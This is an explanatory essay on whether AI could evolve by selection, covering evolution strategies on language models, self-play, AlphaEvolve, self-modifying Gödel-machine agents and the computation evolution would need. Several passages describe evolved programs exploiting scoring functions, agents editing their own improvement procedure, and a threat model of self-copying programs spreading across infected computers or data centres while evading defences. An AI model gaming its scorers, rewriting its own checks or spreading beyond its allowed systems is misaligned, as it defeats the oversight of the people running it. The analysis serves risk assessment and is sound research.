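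Random guessing can be enough to improve a pre-trained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the same training computation, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and chemistry. However, the vote requires 50 answers to every question, and some of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

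### Why so few variants can be enough

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 variants per update. For most of the training, all 30 variants did worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving.

The formula for the squared cosine still applies. With 30 variants and seven billion weights, each update moves the model about 15,000 times as far sideways as it does along the gradient, but the sideways movement does little harm.

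Sideways movement lowers the score only because the score curves downward. The expected drop depends on the square of the distance moved and on the total curvature across all directions. Averaging 30 random changes cancels much of the sideways movement. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, their equations imply that an update loses only about 1/120 as much to curvature as an average variant does. All the variants can therefore score worse than the original, while their relative scores still show which way to move it.

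More variants help only until this loss becomes small. In the Sudoku experiment, the improvement per update levelled off at about 30.

The total curvature can be small if only a few directions matter. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that fine-tuning a pre-trained model in a small number of combined directions could work as well as adjusting all its weights. Salimans and colleagues had made a related point with a simpler example, in which giving a model two copies of every input doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder.

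Later experiments fit this explanation. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that ignoring the smaller changes to the weights loses little performance, and that larger models needed smaller populations. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that the total movement of the weights is within a few percent of what a random walk would produce. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues that this movement damages a model's other abilities, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* concludes that large movements don't necessarily cause forgetting.

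Large pre-trained models evidently tolerate random changes to their weights much better than ordinary machine code tolerates random bit flips. This supports the robustness premise, at least for a population of self-copying models that already exists. But natural selection would lack the averaging that makes evolution strategies work so well. If every altered copy were worse than its parent, a lineage that copied itself exactly would outcompete the others, as the non-mutating programs did in Avida.

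In the Sudoku experiment, smaller changes produced some variants that beat the original, so selection would have had something to favour. But evolution strategies made much less progress with changes of that size, because the differences between variants were mostly noise. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the original model a short way towards the best of 30 variants instead of combining them all. The model improved, but more slowly than when all 30 were combined. Natural selection could not do even this, because a real offspring has to survive with its whole mutation.

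### Training from scratch

Nobody appears to have trained a capable language model from scratch this way. Sarkar and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison with gradient descent, using a small recurrent model that predicted text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 variants per update, it reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte. A small transformer, the usual design for language models, reached 3.58 when trained by basic gradient descent. The evolved model needed about 180 times as many processor-hours. Neither model was good, since large language models get below one bit per byte on similar text. With only two variants per update, the evolved model did much worse, although two can be enough for fine-tuning.

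Chaubard and colleagues trained models with a total of about 8.4 million weights. Splitting the weights between two models that learned independently lowered the error from 2.00 to 1.76 nats (about 2.5 bits) per byte for the same total computation, as the n/d formula would suggest. A single model did no better with 1,024 random directions than with 64, again for the same computation. The output layer still learned from an exact gradient. They also cite a group that pre-trained GPT-2 Small, a language model design from 2019, with random changes.

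Similar methods can be used on large networks. In *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*, Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025) applied one to recurrent networks with up to a billion weights, on tasks such as copying and reversing sequences and predicting text from a small collection. In one test, a network learned a single batch of examples in a nineteenth of the steps it needed with gradient descent. But each step tested 512 random directions and required running the network 1,024 times, so the total computation was probably still more than ten times greater.

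An untrained network has few useful variants nearby. Gan and Isola showed this with a small network that predicted how a curve would continue. Without pre-training, 1,000 random changes to the weights had almost no effect on its predictions. After pre-training on several kinds of curve, similar changes produced many different continuations, some of them close to the correct one. After pre-training only on straight lines, the network already continued a straight line nearly perfectly, and random changes did not improve its predictions.

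The same pattern appeared in language models, where a higher proportion of random changes improved performance in larger models. Pre-training therefore seems to be the main reason later selection is easy. The results with populations of 30 are good evidence that selection can improve a capable model, but weak evidence that it could produce one.

### Whether gradient training is a kind of selection

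There is a mathematical case for treating gradient descent as selection. Imagine a population of networks whose weights are scattered around an average θ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. By Price's equation, selection changes the average weights at a rate equal to the covariance between weights and fitness. If fitness is the score F, this is

Cov(weights, F) = σ E[F(θ + σε) ε]

where E means the average over the whole population. Dividing by σ² gives the quantity that evolution strategies estimate, which approaches the gradient as σ becomes small. Selection therefore moves the average of a narrow population up the gradient, and faster if the population is more varied. Gradient descent on the error calculates this direction without needing the population.

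*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses Price's equation to describe learning algorithms and natural selection with a single law. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) describes natural selection as a way of accumulating information, but treats a full unification with learning as an open problem.

The mathematics is sound, but it describes only how an average changes. Gradient training has one lineage, so there are no variants to select between. Its changes are also directed, because the procedure first calculates what should reduce the error, while mutations arise whether or not they help. Nothing reproduces either, since each update replaces the old weights. Later weights do resemble earlier ones, which would satisfy Hendrycks's idea of retention, but not Lewontin's other two conditions.

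A single set of weights also lacks much of what makes evolving populations interesting. For instance, it can't support parasites or keep a rare type alive until conditions change.

These differences matter more than the shared equation when asking whether AI could evolve without a designer. Gradient descent needs someone to define the error and a procedure to trace it back through the network. It is closer to Turing's experimenter, who finds the cause of a weakness and corrects it, than to a population in which unsuccessful programs die out.

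## Competition and evolutionary search in current machine learning

Developers train today's AI systems mostly with gradient descent, but researchers have often used competition to supply the problems that a system learns from. More recently, they have combined evolutionary search with a trained model to improve programs. One way to judge how much evolution contributes to these systems is to compare the full system with the evolutionary search alone and with the pre-trained model alone.

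### Self-play in games

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote an early self-play program for draughts. It scored positions by adding up features of the board, such as control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. One version, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played against another, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost several times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a local optimum. Samuel reported in 1959 that the program had learned to play better than the average person, although he had chosen all the features himself.

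DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search used these suggestions to look ahead. Gradient descent trained the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the results of the games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost six.

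AlphaZero started without a pre-trained model, so it shows that competition and learning can produce exceptional skill from very little. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, also used selection, replacing its best player only when a newly trained one won at least 55% of their games. AlphaZero didn't need this step and continually updated a single network.

### The AlphaStar league

Ordinary self-play works less well in the strategy game StarCraft II, where strategies can beat one another in a loop. For AlphaStar (2019), DeepMind dealt with this by training agents in a league. The agents first learned to imitate people from nearly a million recorded games, then improved through reinforcement learning. DeepMind regularly added a frozen copy of each agent to the league as a permanent opponent, and after 44 days the league contained about 900 players.

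The three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, spent about a third of their games in ordinary self-play. They played most of the rest against frozen players, particularly those that they found hard to beat. If an agent beat an opponent in a fraction x of their games, the league chose that opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)²

An opponent that the agent beat 90% of the time had a weight of 0.01, while one that it beat 20% of the time had a weight of 0.64 and so came up 64 times as often. If the agent forgot how to beat an old opponent, it soon faced that opponent again.

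The league also trained exploiters to find weaknesses. Some played only against the main agents. If they lost almost every game, they practised against earlier versions of the main agents, chosen with weights proportional to x(1 − x). This is the same curve as in reduced virulence, and it favours evenly matched opponents. Other exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The league often reset exploiters to the network that had imitated people, which helped them find new weaknesses instead of getting better at exploiting old ones.

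AlphaStar reached the game's highest rank, Grandmaster, with all three races, and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind's tests support the design of the league. The main agents became stronger with exploiters than without them, and agents trained only by self-play were more likely to lose to their own past versions. But agents trained without human games did far worse, so the league relied on those games to find competent play, which it then made much stronger and harder to exploit.

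### Hide-and-seek

The agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, also from 2019, had no human games to imitate. Small teams of hiders and seekers moved around a simulated world with boxes and ramps that they could push and lock in place. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point if any hider was visible, and the seekers scored the opposite.

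The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, so the hiders began locking the ramps away first. Much later, the seekers discovered that they could move a box while standing on it, which the designers had not intended. The hiders responded by locking every object, and the whole sequence took hundreds of millions of games.

Hide-and-seek became an arms race in which each side's progress gave the other something new to learn. Nobody had specified the strategies. The agents learned them by reinforcement learning, without selection among inherited variants. Earlier training at hide-and-seek helped on three of five separate tests of abilities such as memory and construction. New strategies stopped appearing once the hiders locked everything, which fits the earlier suggestion that agents in a world with little in it soon run out of things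 to adapt to.

### Language models that set their own problems

Self-play is harder to arrange for general reasoning, because most questions have no winner and no rules that settle the answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using small Python programs as the problems. One language model both proposes and solves them, and running the code checks the answers.

Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, one of which is hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The system runs each proposed program in Python to find its output and rejects programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs.

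The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution. To reward a proposal, the system has the model attempt the problem several times. If it solves the problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A problem the model solves in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. Problems it always or never solves earn nothing, which prevents the disengagement that stalled the number games.

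Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics problems. The table shows their average scores.

| Model and number of weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The score of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. Mathematics scores rose more than coding scores, even though every practice problem was about code.

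The name *Absolute Zero* refers only to this last stage of training. The models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and the gains depended heavily on this earlier training. A network with random weights would write almost no valid programs, so it would have little to practise on. On tasks similar to its practice problems, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones continued to improve.

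The competition between proposing and solving problems contributed less than the method's design might suggest. In tests on a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training the model only to solve problems, not to propose them, still raised the score to 45.4. The score was lower, at 43.8, when the model proposed new problems without seeing earlier ones. Variety in the problems therefore seems to have mattered more than learning to make them suitably difficult.

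Later systems have tried to do without Python. R-Zero uses two copies of a model, one to ask questions and one to answer them. The second copy answers each question several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. These answers became less reliable as the questions got harder, which limits how long the process can usefully continue without an outside source of correct answers. SPICE takes its answers from documents that the model asking the questions can read but the solver can't.

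### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses evolutionary search to improve a program while the language models that edit it stay the same. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following loop:

1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with several other programs as inspiration.
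2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program to score it.
5. It stores promising results in the database, where they can become parents.

The database keeps different kinds of program and partly separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, suggests many edits, and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, suggests fewer but better ones. New programs go through easy tests first and move on to more demanding ones only if they do well.

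*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically provides the score, so the loop is artificial selection by the definitions used here, although the paper describes it as mimicking natural selection. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve cannot modify that scoring function.

The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. For 56 years, the best general method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers needed 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a method with 48, which works for complex numbers. The saving compounds when a large table is repeatedly divided into a 4 × 4 grid of smaller tables. For tables of 1,024 × 1,024, dividing five times reduces the number of multiplications by 1 − (48/49)⁵, or about 10%.

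Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Inside Google, it found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. It also made one operation used in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%.

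A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its large models. Google DeepMind chose which successes to report, so the report doesn't show how often AlphaEvolve fails, but leading laboratories clearly use evolutionary search to build AI.

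### What selection adds

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution by giving the language model the same starting program every time. Progress was significantly worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Using only a small language model also made the matrix multiplication results worse.

Comparing AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, gives some idea of how much the language model matters. FunSearch used small models, needed millions of their suggestions, and evolved functions of up to about 20 lines. AlphaEvolve used stronger models, needed thousands of suggestions, and evolved programs of up to hundreds of lines. Other parts of the system had changed too, so the stronger models don't explain all of the improvement. AlphaEvolve wasn't tested with random edits in place of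 a language model, but they would presumably do much worse than either system's models, as they did in Lehman and colleagues' bug-fixing test.

The test without evolution doesn't separate selection from inheritance, because a model that always starts from the same program can't build on its earlier work. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, came closer by comparing two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each method was allowed $20 of computing per problem. The first simple method asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. The second showed the model a random selection of its earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and asked for more.

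The independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the sequential method did so on six. The table shows three of the problems, and higher scores are better. AlphaEvolve's results are from the original paper and probably cost much more to produce.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
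| Total radius of 26 circles packed into a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could have affected the count. Evolution may also have mattered on the sphere problem, where none of the cheap methods came near AlphaEvolve's result. But if selection generally contributed a great deal, a method that ignored scores should have lost more often.

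*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports, by contrast, that favoring better programs as parents worked better than both random search and always building on the best program. The results are compatible, because selection may help within ShinkaEvolve even if a simpler method can get similar results from a strong model for the same money. The sequential method also retains some selection, since it doesn't build on programs that crash.

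How people set up the problem made a larger difference. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three when most of the hints were missing. On another problem, earlier work had improved the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better), and all the methods reached 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482.

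### What changes from one version to the next

These searches also seem to rarely build up improvements over many generations. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, each with 100 rounds of search. The line of descent from the starting program to the best one typically had only six steps in the mathematical tasks and four in the programming contests. AlphaEvolve's matrix program took 15. The Avida line that evolved EQU took 111, although a language model can make a much larger change in one step than a mutation in Avida can.

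About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines the search had already deleted. Restoring a line doesn't necessarily mean returning to an old idea, but the pattern appeared in nearly every run and resembles the way some models kept returning to the same few programs when asked for mutations. The most common edits adjusted numbers, but edits that changed the program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in outside software were more likely to raise the score.

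Higher scores didn't always mean better programs. Pelleriti and colleagues retested 30 runs from the programming contests on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its visible score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system gained 1,606. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a second AI agent rejects programs that exploit the scoring function.

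### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs that people want, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves the agent that writes the programs. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical, so the agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a change and then tests it.

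The agent consists of a language model and Python code that determines how the model works, including its instructions and tools. The first agent could run commands and edit files, but little else. To reproduce, an agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive that keeps weak agents as well as strong ones.

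The system is more likely to choose an agent as a parent if it has a higher test score and fewer children. In a simplified version, an agent's weight in the selection could be its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has three children would have a weight of 0.1, and one that scores 30% and has no children would have a weight of 0.3. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of reproducing.

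After the search had produced 80 new agents, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible engineering, such as letting the agent view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and having it attempt a task several times and pick the best result.

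Zhang and colleagues also removed each of the main parts in turn. When the original agent made all the changes, instead of improved agents modifying their own code, progress soon slowed. When they removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, one bad change made later progress harder. The full system could recover from such setbacks. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two changes that temporarily lowered the score, much like the damaging mutation that preceded EQU in Avida.

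The language model stayed fixed during the search, but the researchers swapped in other models afterward. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench tasks solved.

| Language model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |

The evolved code helped all three models, which is good evidence that it wasn't just tailored to one of them. But how much it helped depended on the model, and the code could do nothing without one. The search also relied on the model for every new idea. Evolution found better ways to use an ability that training had already produced, and one run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a later version could also retrain its model, but didn't try this.

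Later systems changed how the search chooses parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by combining its results with those of its descendants. If an agent passes five tests out of ten and its two children pass eight and nine out of ten, together they have passed 22 out of 30, so the agent's score is 73% rather than 50%. This favors agents whose descendants perform well, even if their own results are mediocre.

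### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

A fixed test stops being useful when every agent passes it, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems by evolving the agents together with their evaluators, which might be AI reviewers of papers, proofs or code.

The search runs in periods, and the current evaluator stays fixed within each one so that scores remain comparable. New evaluators evolve in the same archive, and the system measures how well they agree with known answers, such as people's decisions to accept or reject papers. At the end of the period, the best new evaluator replaces the current one if it does better, and the system deletes the scores that depended on the old one. In some experiments, the system also rewarded new evaluators for rejecting AI-written work that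 the old one had accepted.

In the main coding experiment, the agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and an evolving code reviewer supplemented ordinary software tests. The researchers compared this with an evolutionary search that used fixed tests and no reviewer. They ran both searches with the model at low reasoning effort, then tested the best agents at three effort levels. The table shows the percentage of unseen tasks solved.

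| Agent | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in a standard, unevolved agent | 68.8 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| Evolved with fixed tests | 75.0 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| Evolved with an evolving reviewer | 82.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

With only 28 unseen tasks, 82.1% and 75.0% correspond to 23 and 21 solved, and a difference of two could easily be luck. On the larger Polyglot test, the evolving reviewer gave 71.7% against 69.9%, or three more tasks out of 166. Giving the model more time to reason also replaced most of what evolution had contributed, shrinking the benefit over the unevolved agent from about 13 points at low effort to less than three at high effort.

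The evidence for evolving evaluators is stronger where no automatic test exists. When Iacob and colleagues kept the paper reviewer fixed, the writer eventually got all 75 test papers accepted, so the reviewer could no longer tell better writers from worse ones, another case of disengagement. The fixed reviewer agreed with human decisions 78% of the time. Agreement was 91% when the system could replace reviewers and 95% when it also tested them on previously accepted AI papers, though the last figure has a wide margin of error.

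In the larger paper-writing experiment, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the best writer from the co-evolving search and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed search. One reviewer had evolved in the same search as the co-evolved writer, but the other three also preferred that writer's papers. No people judged the papers, so it is unclear whether the preferred papers were better science or better suited to AI reviewers.

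The relationship is mostly cooperative, although the name suggests an arms race. Reviewers earn credit for judging accurately, whether or not the agent fails, and 83% of the accepted code changes in the main coding experiment affected software that the coder and the reviewer shared. The known answers also provide an outside check, without which writers and reviewers could drift together towards work that only they valued.

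### Handing the search to the model

In all of these systems, people wrote the procedure that runs the evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, could not change its archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, in which the agents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, another system, Live-SWE-agent, alters its own tools while working on a task rather than between generations.

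Some recent systems have no selection rule. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes one called Meta-Harness, which improves the code around a language model. A coding agent reads every earlier version of that code, with its scores and records of what happened, and decides what to change next. The earlier versions serve more as notes for the agent than as a breeding population. The agent can combine ideas from several versions or work out why one failed, which Turing expected an intelligent experimenter to do better than natural selection.

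## How much computation evolution would need

The fifth premise is that enough computing power is available. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of trials because a trained model supplies the ideas. A population that started without such a model would have to evolve its abilities from scratch, and animals are the only known case in which evolution has produced such abilities.

### The argument from human evolution

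In the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that evolved brains should make people confident of building intelligent machines, just as birds and bats had shown that flight was possible. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two forms of this argument. The argument from problem difficulty is that if a blind process could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too, by whatever method they like. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant evolution and get similar results. Software that evolved without a designer would get no help from engineers, so its prospects depend on how much computation evolution took.

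Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on the number of neurons, because a simulation has to run an animal's brain to find out how well the animal does. They gave each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly and added a factor of ten for other animals, making 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron for one second takes between about one and ten billion operations, depending on the level of detail. To simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year, a computer would need between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ over the whole year. (Shulman and Bostrom give the lower rate as 10³¹, but their inputs multiply to 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second.

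Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy made a similar estimate, known as the evolution anchor, as part of a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, assumed that the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Tiny animals have always vastly outnumbered large ones, so she took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, the total is

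10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

Cotra treated this as a cautious upper estimate. She thought there was about a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. But she assumed that researchers would choose the training method, not that programs would evolve on their own.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to have had the largest training run with a published estimate as of late 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ is about 10¹⁴ times larger. According to the research group Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would use 10⁴¹ calculations in about 20 years.

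The growth would probably run out of energy first. Even at ten trillion operations per joule, a generous figure for today's chips, 10⁴¹ operations would take 10²⁸ joules. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) puts the energy Earth receives from the Sun at 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, so the calculation would use as much energy as Earth receives in 2,500 years.

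### Evolution on the world's machines

Software evolving unaided would have much less computation available than an AI company. If a population of programs spread to a billion computers, each capable of 10¹² operations per second, and used 1% of their processing time, it would have 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁶ a year. That is roughly a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, reaching 10⁴¹ operations would take some 3 × 10¹⁴ years, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

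Even if each program ran for only a million operations, a year of computing would be enough for only 3 × 10²⁰ programs, fewer than the number of nematodes Cotra assumes were alive at any one time.

Even with ten billion computers, each a hundred times faster and devoted entirely to running the evolving programs, 10⁴¹ operations would still take about three billion years.

Getting into an AI data centre would help more than infecting ordinary computers. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs as large as GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so that site could do more in a month than a billion infected computers could in a year. Even so, it would need almost 2 × 10¹³ years to do the computation evolution would need.

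Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is therefore the most important assumption. A billion infected machines could finish in ten years only if that estimate were about 3 × 10¹³ times too high.

### Why the figure may be too high

Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection often works against better brains, which use more energy and may mature more slowly. Much of evolution also has little to do with intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. An engineer could avoid a good deal of this waste, for instance by selecting with increasingly difficult intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), and found no good way to choose between these figures.

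The effect on the estimate for the world's machines is enormous.

| Saving compared with Cotra's estimate | Time needed on the infected billion |
|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10¹⁴ years |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 billion years |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 32,000 years |
| 25 orders of magnitude | A thousandth of a second |

The estimate runs from a millisecond to more than 20,000 times the age of the universe, so it can't show by itself whether the premise is true. Most of these savings depend on an engineer. Nobody would set graded tests for programs competing to survive on other people's computers, and those programs would spend much of their effort evading defences, which is the sort of contest Shulman and Bostrom count as waste.

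Current AI shows that engineers can use far less computation than evolution did. Training GPT-6 Astra took as much computation as less than two minutes of animal evolution, at Cotra's average rate of 10²⁵ operations per second. Cotra calculated that AlphaStar's training was equivalent to less than a second, although AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. These systems are efficient largely because of gradient descent and human data. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives an estimate that improved methods now make AI training about three times more efficient every year, but a population evolving by natural selection would not automatically benefit from them.

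Unaided programs might still save a lot of computation by starting from existing code. For example, they could copy a sorting routine from the machine they were on instead of evolving one. But the head start might have to be very large. Suppose a population began with the abilities of the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, which lived about six million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under ten million, and Open Philanthropy considers 10¹⁵ operations per second more likely than not enough to match a human brain. Ten million such brains running for six million years would perform about 2 × 10³⁶ operations, which would take the billion infected machines six billion years.

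Starting with a trained language model would remove most of the requirement, but only by assuming the ability that has to evolve.

### Why the figure may be too low

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that Cotra counted only the computation inside brains. What a neuron does depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a simulation has to include the animal's surroundings, just as a program learning Go needs a board to play on. Sempere is unsure how detailed the surroundings must be, and suggests a range from the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, to a planet as complex as Earth.

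Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for one copy of Minecraft for a billion years would add only about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. But one copy could hardly hold 10²¹ animals, and giving each animal its own copy would raise the total to about 5 × 10⁴⁸. They also report a blogger's estimate that simulating living things and their environment atom by atom would take 10⁶⁰ operations. That estimate assumes one operation per atom per second, which is almost certainly too few.

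Such detail may be unnecessary. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Sempere's post suggests that evolution could work by having AI play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expect an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. This is plausible when someone designs the environment, but in the experiments with Tierra and Avida, simple worlds soon ran out of things to adapt to unless researchers added suitable tasks.

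Programs evolving on the world's computers would not need computation to simulate an environment, because real networks, users and other software would provide one. But a real environment can't be sped up. If defenders take three days to respond to a new worm, the worm's descendants face about 120 responses a year, however fast their processors are. Shulman and Bostrom raise the same problem for robots evolving in the physical world, where they think repeating important evolutionary steps might take millions of years.

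### Whether evolution was lucky

All these estimates assume that evolution on a planet like Earth usually produces intelligence if it has enough time. People can't infer this from their own existence, because only planets where intelligence evolved have observers (an observation selection effect). Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one where only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both universes, every evolved civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet. If Earth was extraordinarily lucky, a simulation that reran its history would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence.

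How much the selection effect weakens the argument depends on how observers should reason, which is disputed. Suppose a coin toss determines whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see the room number, so once you see it, the two are equally likely.

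Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption strongly favours universes where intelligence evolves easily, because they contain far more observers like us. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, it favours them by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. The same reasoning makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if there was any chance of this to begin with. This seems too strong a conclusion from so little, so it is safer to look for evidence in the history of life.

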